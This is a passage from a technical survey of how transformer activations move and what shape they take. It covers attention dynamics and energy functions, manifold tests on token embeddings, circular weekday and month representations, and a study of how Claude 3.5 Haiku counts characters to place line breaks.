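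Rotation also appears in a simpler form of attention. *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) removes the exponentials from the attention weights and studies tokens in two dimensions. The tokens cluster for a broad class of matrices and oscillate for others. The oscillations have a hidden Hamiltonian structure, which means that they conserve a quantity physicists would call an energy, like the total energy of a frictionless pendulum. Because this energy stays constant, the oscillating tokens are not moving downhill on it.

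### Evidence for chaos

With other weights, the motion of three tokens may never repeat. Mireles James changed the value matrix to [[−0.05, −2.3], [2.3, −0.05]], which makes nearby trajectories move away from the shared circling motion. In simulations with this matrix, the tokens could settle into a different repeating cycle at β = 0.55, and their motion looked chaotic at β = 1.25.

The evidence for chaos comes from *Lyapunov exponents*. An exponent of λ means that a tiny gap between two states grows or shrinks on average like e^(λt). A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state space, and at β = 1.25 the three exponents were about 0.11, 0 and −0.31. At a rate of 0.11, a tiny gap doubles roughly every six units of time.

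The largest simulation had 60 tokens in 20 groups of three. One attention head connected the tokens within each group, and a second, weaker head connected the groups. Of the 40 largest exponents, 26 were above 0.01, and a second run from a different starting state gave the same count. Twenty unconnected groups would have had only 20 such exponents, so connecting them made the system more unstable. But in a six-token system, putting all the connections into a single head at the same nominal strength replaced the chaos with what looked like a regular cycle.

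This is strong numerical evidence of chaos, though not a proof. It is less clear how far it applies to language models. Mireles James chose the weights by hand and kept them constant. The 60-token runs discarded the first 2,000 units of time and measured for another 16,000, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. The simulations show what attention can do when its weights are unrestricted, but not how it behaves after training.

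### Looser conditions and looped models

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, looked for energy functions under weaker conditions. The query-key product, like any square matrix, is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. They proved that a single head has an energy function if V equals the symmetric part and if the antisymmetric part has no effect on any pair of vectors the tokens can reach.

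With several heads, the total energy is the sum of one energy per head. This total falls if every head meets a similar condition and the heads work in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so that one head's output never cancels the energy decrease from another. The proof omits the projection onto the sphere. These results cover more networks than the original theorem, but ordinary training does not impose their conditions either.

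Tomihari and Karakida then used the *Jacobian*, which doesn't require an energy function. It is the matrix that converts a tiny change in the state at one step into the resulting change at the next. Complex eigenvalues of the Jacobian indicate rotation. A pure rotation in continuous time keeps every vector at the same length, but a network updates its state in separate steps, and each straight step along a tangent ends slightly outside the circle. If a step has length η and the rotation has speed ω, the vector grows by a factor of √(1 + η²ω²). With ηω = 0.5, that is 12% per step and about sixfold after 16 steps. In the simplest case, normalisation divides by exactly this factor. It stops the vector from growing but lets it keep turning, so a network can be stable without ever settling.

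Their experiments used *looped* models, which apply one attention layer repeatedly. The weights are the same in every loop, so these models should suit the landscape picture better than an ordinary transformer. They were trained to fill in Sudoku grids using 16 loops. Models with high accuracy had Lyapunov exponents close to zero, and the largest exponent was typically about 0.1, on the chaotic side of zero. Models with symmetric weights had negative exponents, as expected of a system that settles, and solved fewer puzzles.

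That comparison is weaker than it looks because Tomihari and Karakida trained the symmetric models for one pass through the data, against 100 for the main models. Longer training was unstable for the symmetric models. In a better test, they added a penalty during training that pushed the weights towards the multi-head energy conditions. As the penalty grew, the exponents and the accuracy both fell. The method also forced some matrices to be orthogonal, which reduced accuracy even without the penalty, but this does not explain why accuracy fell further as the penalty grew.

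They also trained a looped model with 96 million weights on a small collection of English text. Its largest exponent was about 0.2, and its loss on new text was 5.67, close to GPT-2's 5.58 on the same task. On this evidence, training does not push attention towards a landscape even when the weights repeat, and forcing it in that direction does harm. However, the looped models had no MLP blocks or causal masks.

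### Networks with an energy built in

Engineers can also start with an energy function and derive the network from it. A modern Hopfield network is an associative memory that compares a state ξ with a set of stored patterns kⱼ. Up to a constant, its energy is

E(ξ) = ½|ξ|² − (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·ξ)

The network replaces ξ with an attention-weighted average of the stored patterns. This update never raises E, whether the step is full-sized or infinitely small. It has the same form as attention, which is why people sometimes describe transformers as associative memories with a landscape. But the network's stored patterns are fixed, whereas in self-attention each token draws on other tokens that are also changing, so the landscape changes too.

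The Energy Transformer, a 2023 design, deals with this by using one energy for all the tokens together. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026) works with a function of the same form and shows that its downhill direction combines two forces on each token, one from the tokens it draws on and another from the tokens that draw on it. Ordinary attention has a counterpart only to the first force. Adding the second to a model that writes from left to right would require sending information from later tokens back to earlier ones, which the model's causal mask forbids.

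Bethencourt de León and Holm also prove that attention minimises a *free energy*, which balances high matching scores against evenly spread weights. This holds for any query-key product, symmetric or not. It differs from the landscape claim because the minimisation is over the attention weights, with the tokens held fixed. Once the tokens move, their scores change, and the free energy can go up. They obtain an energy that falls for the whole system by giving the tokens momentum and letting the attention weights adjust gradually, neither of which happens in a standard transformer.

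### From the particle model to a deployed transformer

A deployed language model differs from the particle model in several ways, and each of them affects the energy.

In *YuriiFormer*, Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) interpret attention as a step on an energy like H, and an MLP block as a step on a second energy that acts on each token separately. But learned matrices alter both steps. If g is the uphill direction and a matrix M changes the step from g to Mg, the height changes at a rate of g·Mg. This rate is positive if M is the identity, negative if M is minus the identity and zero if M is a quarter-turn. Zimin and colleagues therefore decline to describe transformers as consistently minimising or maximising a fixed energy.

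The landscape picture still helped them design a better network. They replaced the plain steps with a faster optimisation method that carries momentum from one layer to the next, and the new network beat a standard one of the same size on two text datasets. This supports the claim that the landscape picture is a useful aid, since it led to a successful experiment without being strictly true.

**Causal masks.** In a model that generates text, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) shows that this system no longer has the gradient structure of the original theorem. The paper still proves that when V is the identity matrix, the tokens converge to a single cluster for any query-key product. The first token draws only on itself, so it never moves. The second moves towards the first, and later tokens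 follow. The tokens converge because information flows in one direction, and the proof does not use H.

*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves part of a conjecture that the tokens form two clusters for certain other value matrices, and extends the result to weights that change with depth. Researchers who see activations converge in a trained model therefore cannot conclude that an energy function caused the convergence.

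The heads in a real layer have separate matrices and add their outputs, so one head could raise another head's energy. The perpendicular subspaces in Tomihari and Karakida's theorem prevent this, but an ordinary model has no such restriction.

A theorem about infinitely small steps does not guarantee anything about a full layer, because a longer step can overshoot a valley, as in training with too high a learning rate. Many models also normalise only the copy of the vector that a block takes in, so the residual stream does not stay on a sphere.

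Because the layers have different weights, they might not share an energy function even if each one moved activations downhill on its own. For example, the first layer could move an activation to the left, lowering the first layer's energy, and the second could move it back to where it started, lowering the second layer's energy.

A forward pass has a finite number of layers, so it may stop long before it reaches the bottom of any landscape. Alcalde and colleagues studied the case where β is large, so that each token draws mostly on its best matches. They proved that the tokens quickly gather near a set that depends on all three matrices, and stay there for a time that grows with the logarithm of β. In some of their simulations, the tokens later moved to a different set that depends only on V. Alcalde and colleagues consider the early phase more relevant to real models.

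### Why an energy function can be trivial

The three circling tokens have no landscape because they return to an earlier state. A transformer with a fixed number of layers may never return to one. If the circling tokens always started at the same point and stopped after half a turn, the negative of the angle they had covered would be a valid energy function. Similarly, if the state includes the layer number, the number of layers remaining is an energy function for every transformer, trained or not.

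Requiring the energy to depend only on the activation hardly helps, because each activation vector has thousands of components and exactly the same one is very unlikely to occur at two different layers. If no activation repeats across layers, each one identifies its layer, so "layers remaining" is a function of the activation. Writing out that function would take an enormous table with an entry for every activation the model can produce. The claim that a transformer has some energy function is therefore nearly always true and almost uninformative.

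A useful landscape must be *compact*, meaning its description is much shorter than a list of everything the model does. It must also *predict* something, such as the direction of the next step, where the state will stop, or which disturbances it will recover from. The table of layers remaining meets neither requirement. The function H meets both when the conditions of the gradient theorem hold, because a single matrix P fixes all the heights and the slopes give every token's direction.

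Some cases fall in between. Tomihari and Karakida examine AKOrN, a looped network whose developers noticed that a simple quantity tends to fall as the network works on a Sudoku puzzle. Let yᵢ be the sum of the input for token i and the output of attention. The quantity is

E = −Σᵢ xᵢ·yᵢ

and it gets lower as each token's vector lines up with its yᵢ. No theorem guarantees that it falls, but it is compact, and lower values go with better answers. It therefore has some value as a summary.

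Tomihari and Karakida also offer an explanation in linear algebra. The attention update behaves much like multiplication by a fixed matrix, and repeated multiplication turns a vector towards the directions that the matrix stretches most. During a run, the share of the state in the top 2% of these directions rose to nearly 40%. The landscape description would be better only if it predicted something that this explanation does not.

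### How common a state is

People also use "energy" for a quantity that has nothing to do with the direction of motion. If p(x) is the probability of finding the system near state x, one can define

U(x) = −log p(x)

so that common states are low and rare ones are high. This *density energy* exists for any model and any collection of texts, given some method of smoothing the data. The energy in the gradient theorem is a *dynamic energy*, because it has to fall as the system moves. The density energy does not have to.

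A clock's pendulum shows how much the two can differ. It moves slowly near the ends of its swing and fast through the middle, so a photograph taken at a random moment will most likely show it near one end. The density energy of its position is therefore lowest at the two ends, where the pendulum is physically highest, and the pendulum moves uphill in density energy whenever it swings from an end toward the middle. The three circling tokens move at constant speed, so their density energy is the same all the way round the circle.

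The two energies agree in some systems. If a particle moves downhill and also receives random kicks of a constant average strength, then after a long time −log p(x) is proportional to the dynamic energy, plus a constant. Physicists often work with such systems, which may be why the two meanings are confused. A forward pass has no random kicks and does not run for a long time.

The density energy also depends on which texts the researcher uses. Replacing recipes with legal opinions would change which activations are common, and so move the valleys, without changing the weights or the rules of motion. A map of common activations can still be useful, for example for choosing a steering path that avoids activations the model rarely produces, but its valleys are not evidence that activations move toward them.

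## Measurement: do activations lie on a manifold, and why do curves appear?

Infinitely many smooth curves pass through any finite set of points, so a measurement can count against the claim that activations lie on a manifold only if the claim also limits the manifold's dimension, its smoothness and the scale of measurement.

One measure of a manifold's smoothness is its *reach*, the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A curve that runs through thousands of scattered points has to turn sharply or pass close to itself, so its reach is tiny.

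The same object can have different dimensions at different scales. A garden hose looks like a line from across the lawn, but up close it is a two-dimensional surface. At the smallest scale, a finite set of activations is a collection of isolated points, which has dimension zero.

### Counting neighbours

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) introduces a test that can reject the hypothesis that a set of vectors lies on a manifold. The paper applies the test to *input token embeddings*, the vectors that a model looks up before the first layer. Each token has one embedding, the same in every text, so GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary gives 50,257 points.

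The test takes one token at a time. A program computes the distance from that token to every other token, and then counts how many tokens lie within a radius r as r grows. On a manifold of dimension d with evenly spread tokens, the count is roughly

N(r) ≈ C rᵈ

where C is a constant. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a plane. Taking logarithms gives

log N(r) ≈ log C + d log r

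so a plot of log N against log r is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53. The rule holds only for radii smaller than the reach, because a larger ball may take in a different part of the manifold that has curled back towards the token. The last step is to look for a radius at which the slope changes. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so a significant break counts against it.

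Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, that the tokens form what they call a *fibre bundle*, which can have a lower dimension at long range than at short range. A long, narrow strip of paper is an example. A small disc fits inside the strip, so its area grows as r². A larger disc sticks out on both sides, so the area of paper it covers grows only as r, and the slope drops from 2 to 1. The slope can fall in a fibre bundle but never rise. It would rise if, for example, a token lay on a thin thread leading to a dense ball of other tokens.

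| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Tokens that fail the fibre bundle test | Median dimension, short range | Median dimension, long range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 (0.14%) | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 (0.10%) | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 (0.12%) | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (0.11%) | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Many of the failures could be due to chance. A token failed if its p-value was below 0.001, which would happen about once in a thousand tests even if every neighbourhood were perfectly smooth. Testing every token separately at that threshold would give about 50 chance failures each in GPT-2 and Pythia and about 32 in each of the other two models, which is close to the actual counts. Robinson and colleagues write that the smallest p-values they report, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, account for multiple testing.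 Even if those values were uncorrected, multiplying each by the number of tokens would give at most about 0.01. Each model therefore very probably has at least one irregular token, but it is less certain that any of them has dozens.

The variation in dimension is better evidence against a single manifold. In GPT-2, the short-range estimate is below 20 for a quarter of the tokens and above 531 for another quarter. Robinson and colleagues found three peaks in the distribution. Numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions have low dimensions, single English words are in the middle, and word fragments mostly have high ones. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found a range of dimensions, and the low-dimensional tokens often formed clusters of related meaning.

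The estimates depend heavily on scale. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) used an earlier version of the neighbour count and put the median dimension of Llemma's non-numeric tokens at 10.5. That agrees with the long-range figure of 11 in the table, but the short-range figure is 4,096, the dimension of the entire space. High estimates are also fragile because they rest on a very narrow range of radii. At a dimension of 389, a 1% increase in radius multiplies the count by about 48.

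A failed test doesn't prove that the space has a join. The researchers estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and if the true reach is smaller than they estimated, the tokens could still lie on a manifold that bends sharply. But some failures have a plausible linguistic explanation. Tokens that failed the fibre bundle test include "affect", "monitor" and "wins", each of which can be a noun or a verb, and a word with two unrelated uses might lie where two regions meet.

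Robinson and colleagues predict that a prompt containing an irregular token will get less stable responses than a prompt with the same meaning that avoids it. They support this with a theorem. Let w be the length of the text the model can take in, ℓ the dimension of the embedding space, d the dimension of a manifold that contains all the tokens, and m the number of output tokens one collects. If

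2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

then for nearly all transformers, in a mathematical sense, the irregularities carry over into the output. For Mistral, with w = ℓ = 4,096 and d = 48, 97 output tokens are enough.

But they did not measure any responses. Trained transformers are not chosen at random, so they could be among the exceptions. Even if the output keeps an irregular shape, it need not be sensitive, because a smooth map can carry one sharp corner to another without magnifying small differences near it.

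These results are only about the input embeddings. The embedding of "May" is the same in a sentence about spring as in one about a former prime minister, while its activation in a later layer depends on the rest of the text. Activations for the months could form a loop in the middle of a model whether or not the input embeddings lie on a manifold.

### The shape that linear features would make

Joins and changes of dimension may seem to favour some exotic geometry over the linear representation hypothesis. In fact, the linear hypothesis predicts them. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write it as

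h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ, with every aⱼ > 0

where h is an activation, the c's are the directions of the few features present in the text, and each a is the strength of a feature.

Suppose there are four features with perpendicular directions c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄, and any text has at most two of them. If features 1 and 2 are present, the activation lies in a flat wedge between c₁ and c₂. The six pairs of features give six wedges. When feature 2 fades out, the activation reaches the edge of its wedge, the ray along c₁. The wedges for features 1 and 3 and for features 1 and 4 share that edge, so three flat sheets meet there like pages at the spine of a book, and the area around the edge doesn't look like a plane however far you zoom in.

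The result is a stratified space. Mackey and colleagues call it *conic* because multiplying any activation in it by a positive number gives another point in the same piece. The dimension of each piece matches the number of features in the text, so a text with five features gives a point in a five-dimensional piece. If the linear hypothesis is true, a layer's activations therefore don't form a single smooth manifold, even though every piece is flat.

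Some features may be curved, such as a loop for the days of the week. Mackey and colleagues allow for this by adding one point from each curved feature that is present:

h = (sum of linear features) + p₁ + p₂ + …

where p₁ might be a point on the weekday loop and p₂ a point on the month loop. The set of all such sums is a *Minkowski sum*. Adding a circle to a line segment perpendicular to it gives a tube, and adding two circles in perpendicular planes gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. On this view, a layer has no one big manifold. It has many small ones, which combine in different ways depending on the text.

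### Separating flat parts from curved ones

If activations have this form, one can try to separate the linear part from the curved part without knowing the features. A ray from the origin lies within its own tangent space, but a circle around the origin does not. At the point (cos t, sin t), the tangent direction is (−sin t, cos t), and

(cos t, sin t) · (−sin t, cos t) = 0

so the point has no component along its own tangent. Mackey and colleagues therefore split each activation into a *tangent part*, which should contain the linear features, and a *normal part* perpendicular to it, which should contain the curved ones.

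The difficulty is finding the tangent space. Their main method takes the 128 input embeddings nearest to a token's and finds the directions in which they vary. It then uses the network's Jacobian to calculate how small changes in those directions, for the current token and the 15 before it, would move the activation at a later layer. The alternative is to collect real activations, take the 128 nearest to the one of interest, and find the directions in which they vary.

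They checked the method on a small network whose geometry they could work out independently. The network added two numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours, so that 50 + 10 = 7. It also copied a list of eight numbers, only two of which were non-zero. For the addition, it had learned to place each number n on two circles, at angles of 2π × 10n/53 and 2π × 19n/53. These *Fourier circles* occupied four dimensions, and the copied list occupied another eight.

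Mackey and colleagues then replaced the network's activations with only one of their two parts. With only the tangent part, the network copied the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell to chance. With only the normal part, it added perfectly but could no longer copy. The method based on nearby activations was less accurate because some of the neighbours came from other pieces of the stratified space.

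The result is clean, but the case was easy. The network had 16 dimensions and needed only 12, so nothing had to overlap, and its loops were nearly perfect circles centred on the origin. Mackey and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee the normal part will capture other curved shapes. The method could also fail if a feature's strength varies. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* describes a curved feature as a point on a loop multiplied by a strength that depends on the text. As the strength varies, the loop sweeps out a cone. The tangent plane at any point on a cone contains the line from the tip to that point, so the method would classify the feature as linear.

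For three language models, they used the J-lens to measure how much readable content each part contained. The J-lens is a linear map that approximates the average effect of an activation on the final layer and converts it into a ranking of all tokens. Each test has a target word that an intermediate step should involve, such as a partial result in a calculation. The table gives the target's median rank (lower is better) from the whole activation, the tangent part and the normal part, in that order.

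| Test | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 5 / 3 / 12,723 | 15 / 29 / 19 | 16 / 23 / 104 |
| Arithmetic | 35 / 6 / 12,942 | 7 / 26 / 3 | 7 / 17 / 16 |
| Several languages | 6 / 5 / 704 | 9 / 7 / 48 | 3 / 3 / 41 |
| Correcting typos | 65.5 / 30.5 / 3,923.5 | 14.5 / 9 / 165.5 | 2 / 1 / 539.5 |
| Rhymes | 1.5 / 1.5 / 6,471 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 47 |
| Unstated associations | 2,658 / 776 / 20,893 | 1,461.5 / 945 / 2,931 | 114.5 / 71.5 / 923.5 |

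In Qwen, the tangent part is at least as good as the whole activation on every test, and the normal part is nearly useless. OLMo and LLaMA show the same pattern on language tasks but not on arithmetic. In OLMo, the normal part gives a better arithmetic ranking than the tangent part or the whole activation. In LLaMA, either part alone is worse than the whole. This is roughly what one would expect if most features are linear and a few are curved, since other studies have found loops and curves for numbers.

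The comparison somewhat favours linear features because the J-lens is itself a linear map. The tangent spaces are also uncertain. In OLMo, the two estimates of them overlapped only slightly more than random spaces would, and the space based on nearby activations contained about 98% of the activation, leaving almost no normal component. Mackey and colleagues also show that some readouts, including the J-lens, depend partly on how the network behaves away from natural activations.

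Tangent spaces give another estimate of dimension. At layer 16, they took up roughly 13% of the available dimensions in Qwen, 10% in LLaMA and 5% in OLMo. Those percentages still amount to hundreds of dimensions, so a loop or curve plotted for one property covers a small part of how activations can vary.

### When a manifold is only a cloud of points

Some researchers use "manifold" for any cloud of activations from one class, such as all the activations a vision model produces for pictures of dogs. The cloud need not be smooth or have a fixed dimension. These researchers care about how easily they can separate it from the cloud for another class.

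Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) use the word in this sense in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a model that writes out its working, evaluate 256 nested logical expressions step by step. For each step, the activations from expressions where that step's answer is True form one manifold, and the activations from expressions where it is False form the other.

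They then computed the *manifold capacity*, 2/N\*, where N\* is roughly the number of random directions one must keep for a flat boundary to still separate the two clouds. The capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote that step's answer, then fell. It rose again, though less, when a later step needed the answer. A trained probe could still read the answer long after the capacity had dropped, which is a further reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence that the model is using the information.

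None of this requires a curved surface, because two round blobs far apart would also have a high capacity. Chun and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of their activations at around 10, using a method that compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal when the dimension is high. The tangent-space study found hundreds of dimensions, and the difference is probably due in part to the prompts, since all 256 expressions had the same structure and the model followed a fixed format.

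### How a week becomes a circle

Loops appear in many models, and simple mathematics explains why. Suppose that a model gives each day of the week a vector, and that the dot product of two vectors measures how similar the days are. Let each day have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days before and after it, and 0 with the rest. From Monday to Sunday, the similarities form the matrix

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
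|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mon** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Tue** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wed** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Thu** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fri** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Sat** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Sun** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the matrix *circulant*. It encodes only that each day resembles its two neighbours and that the week repeats, with no explicit reference to a circle.

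The main directions in which the seven vectors vary come from the matrix's eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that the matrix merely rescales. Number the days n = 0 to 6 and try the wave vₙ = cos(2πkn/7), which completes k cycles in a week. Multiplying it by the matrix adds half of each neighbour's value to each day's own:

vₙ + 0.5(vₙ₋₁ + vₙ₊₁) = (1 + cos(2πk/7)) vₙ

The wave keeps its shape, so it is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 + cos(2πk/7). The same is true of the sine wave. The eigenvalues are therefore 2 for k = 0, 1.62 (twice) for k = 1, 0.78 (twice) for k = 2 and 0.10 (twice) for k = 3.

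To recover the days' coordinates, one scales each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplies it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The k = 0 wave is constant, so it gives every day the same coordinate and has no effect on the differences between them. The largest differences come from the pair with eigenvalue 1.62, which gives day n the coordinates

0.68 × (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

These are seven evenly spaced points on a circle, in the order of the week. A plot of the two most important directions would show just this circle.

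The circle accounts for 65% of the variation between the days, and the k = 2 pair accounts for another 31%. The k = 2 pair goes round twice in a week, which bends the loop out of the plane of the circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds* reports a similar bend in Mistral 7B, where the loops for weekdays and months look fairly circular in two dimensions but weave up and down in the third.

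### From word counts to curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that real loops form in the same way, with similarities that come from text. Their proofs are about *word embedding models* such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it. To a good approximation, these models learn the top eigenvectors of the matrix

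Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢ is how often word i appears and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear near each other. An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

For months, Karkada and colleagues found that the entry depends almost entirely on the number of months between the two words. March and April have about the same value as August and September. They call this *translation symmetry*, and for months it makes the matrix circulant. The months then lie on a loop made of waves with 1, 2, 3 and more cycles per year. If the entries fade exponentially with the time between two months, the size of the wave with n cycles is proportional to

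√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ determines how slowly they fade. Slow waves are larger than fast ones, so the first two dimensions show a circle and later ones add ripples. Years do not wrap round, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples, much like the curve for character counts. The predicted shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and also the activations of a language model.

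To test whether the loop depends on sentences that mention two months, Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from a matrix for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year affects a large part of the matrix. Deleting 144 of its 625 million entries hardly changes its leading eigenvectors. In a smaller version of the experiment, a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, whereas number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

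The theory is less complete for transformers, which adjust each activation to its context. For example, "May" is ambiguous, and when Karkada and colleagues gave a language model a prompt that made clear the word meant the month, the loop became rounder from layer to layer. Counts of word pairs alone cannot explain that change, because something in the forward pass has to produce it.

### Distance along a curve

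*The Origins of Representation Manifolds* addresses a related question, which is what the distances on a loop or curve mean. Starting from its definition of a feature as a metric space, the paper makes two assumptions. One is that each value of the feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The other is that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance between the values:

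cos(u, v) = g(D²)

Here u and v are vectors of length 1 for the two values, D is the distance between the values, and g is a smooth function that decreases from g(0) = 1. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so for small D,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2g(D²) ≈ −2g′(0) D²

Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step in the feature. Adding up the steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the feature, with the same ratio. Straight-line distance between far-apart points need not be proportional to distance in the feature, because the curve may bend back on itself.

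The paper tests this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years came in almost exactly the right order along the curve, but recent years were too spread out for the distances to match the number of years between them. The fit was much better with log(2019 − year) in place of the year (OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019), with a correlation of 0.99 between distance along the curve and distance on the log scale. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about four times as long as the one from 1909 to 1919. For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, the correlation was 0.97, and for colours the match was only weakly plausible.

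A high correlation means less when the researcher chooses the scale after seeing the data. Any curve of finite length that does not cross itself matches *some* scale perfectly, because one can define the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. The logarithmic scale is simple and has a sensible interpretation, but a fair test would fix it in advance and apply it to another model. For colours and dates, the analysis also kept only the first few dimensions, although the discarded ones often contained clear structure. The analysis estimated distance along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, which can create false shortcuts.

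Choosing between shapes is hard even with a numerical score. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared seven candidates, including lines, circles and separate clusters. For each shape, they found the linear projection of the activations in which the distances between points best matched those in the ideal shape, then measured the error on new prompts. The scores were often so close that the researchers needed further statistical tests to pick a winner. In three models, a circle fitted dates best when the prompt asked who had done something first, but clusters fitted best when it asked who was born in a particular season. So the shape depends on the task as well as on the statistics of the training text.

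### Why a curve bends, and whether the bends matter

A model could represent a range of values with a simple arc, so the extra bends need an explanation. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds* suggests that they make later computation easier. Let z be a value between 0 and 1. If its vector changes only in proportion to z, a later block that takes a weighted sum of the coordinates can produce only an output that rises or falls steadily with z. If the vector is (1, z, z²), which traces a curve, a weighted sum can also produce

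z² − z + 0.25 = (z − 0.5)²

which is lowest for middle values and higher at both ends. Each additional bend gives later layers more functions to choose from.

Karkada and colleagues explain the ripples from word counts alone, without assuming that the ripples are useful. Both accounts could be true, because training could produce ripples from the statistics of text and later layers could then come to depend on them. But the circles and ripples also appear in word embedding models, which have no later layers to use them. Finding a curve in a transformer is therefore no evidence that the transformer computes with it, however well a theory predicts the curve's shape. Testing whether it does requires tracing what later layers do with the curve or changing the activations, for example by steering a model from one weekday to another.

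## Reverse engineering: how a model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in October 2025, is the most detailed attempt to trace what later layers do with a curve. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, determines where to break a line of text.

### The task

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model predicting the next token in these documents must also predict line breaks. A person can see when a line is full, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't include each token's character count, and the text usually doesn't specify the line width.

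Suppose a text has a line width of 50 characters, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits. Haiku predicts correctly in both cases.

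Gurnee and colleagues produced many examples with known answers by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserting new ones between words, at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku gave newlines a high probability in the right places by the third line.

### A curve and ten features

The researchers started with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features responded smoothly to the *character count*, the number of characters since the last newline. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so two features are active at most counts, and they get wider as the count rises. Place cells in mammal brains work similarly, each firing when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

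Next, for each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the layer-2 activations of all tokens at that count. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. In that six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the three leading directions. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

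The 95% figure applies only to the averaged activations. Averaging over many tokens removes most of the variation between texts, so the figure does not mean that individual activations lie on the curve. Probes trained to read the count from single activations after layer 1 had a typical error of five characters.

It would be simpler if the count were just a position along one straight line. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, seems to support this. After layer 1 it had an R² of 0.985, meaning that its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. But consider a perfect helix on which count n has the coordinates

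(cos(2πn/50), sin(2πn/50), n/50)

A probe with weights 0, 0 and 50 returns n exactly (R² = 1), even though the points wind around three times between n = 0 and n = 150. The probe works as long as the count rises steadily along one direction, whatever happens in the others.

An R² of 0.985 also leaves a typical error of about 5 characters, which is more than the 4 characters in "tin" and its space. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of about 43, and 43 × √0.015 is about 5.

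### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 values. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. Normalisation would then rescale the vectors to similar lengths and bring the counts back together. Using 150 perpendicular directions would keep the counts apart but take up far too much of the activation space.

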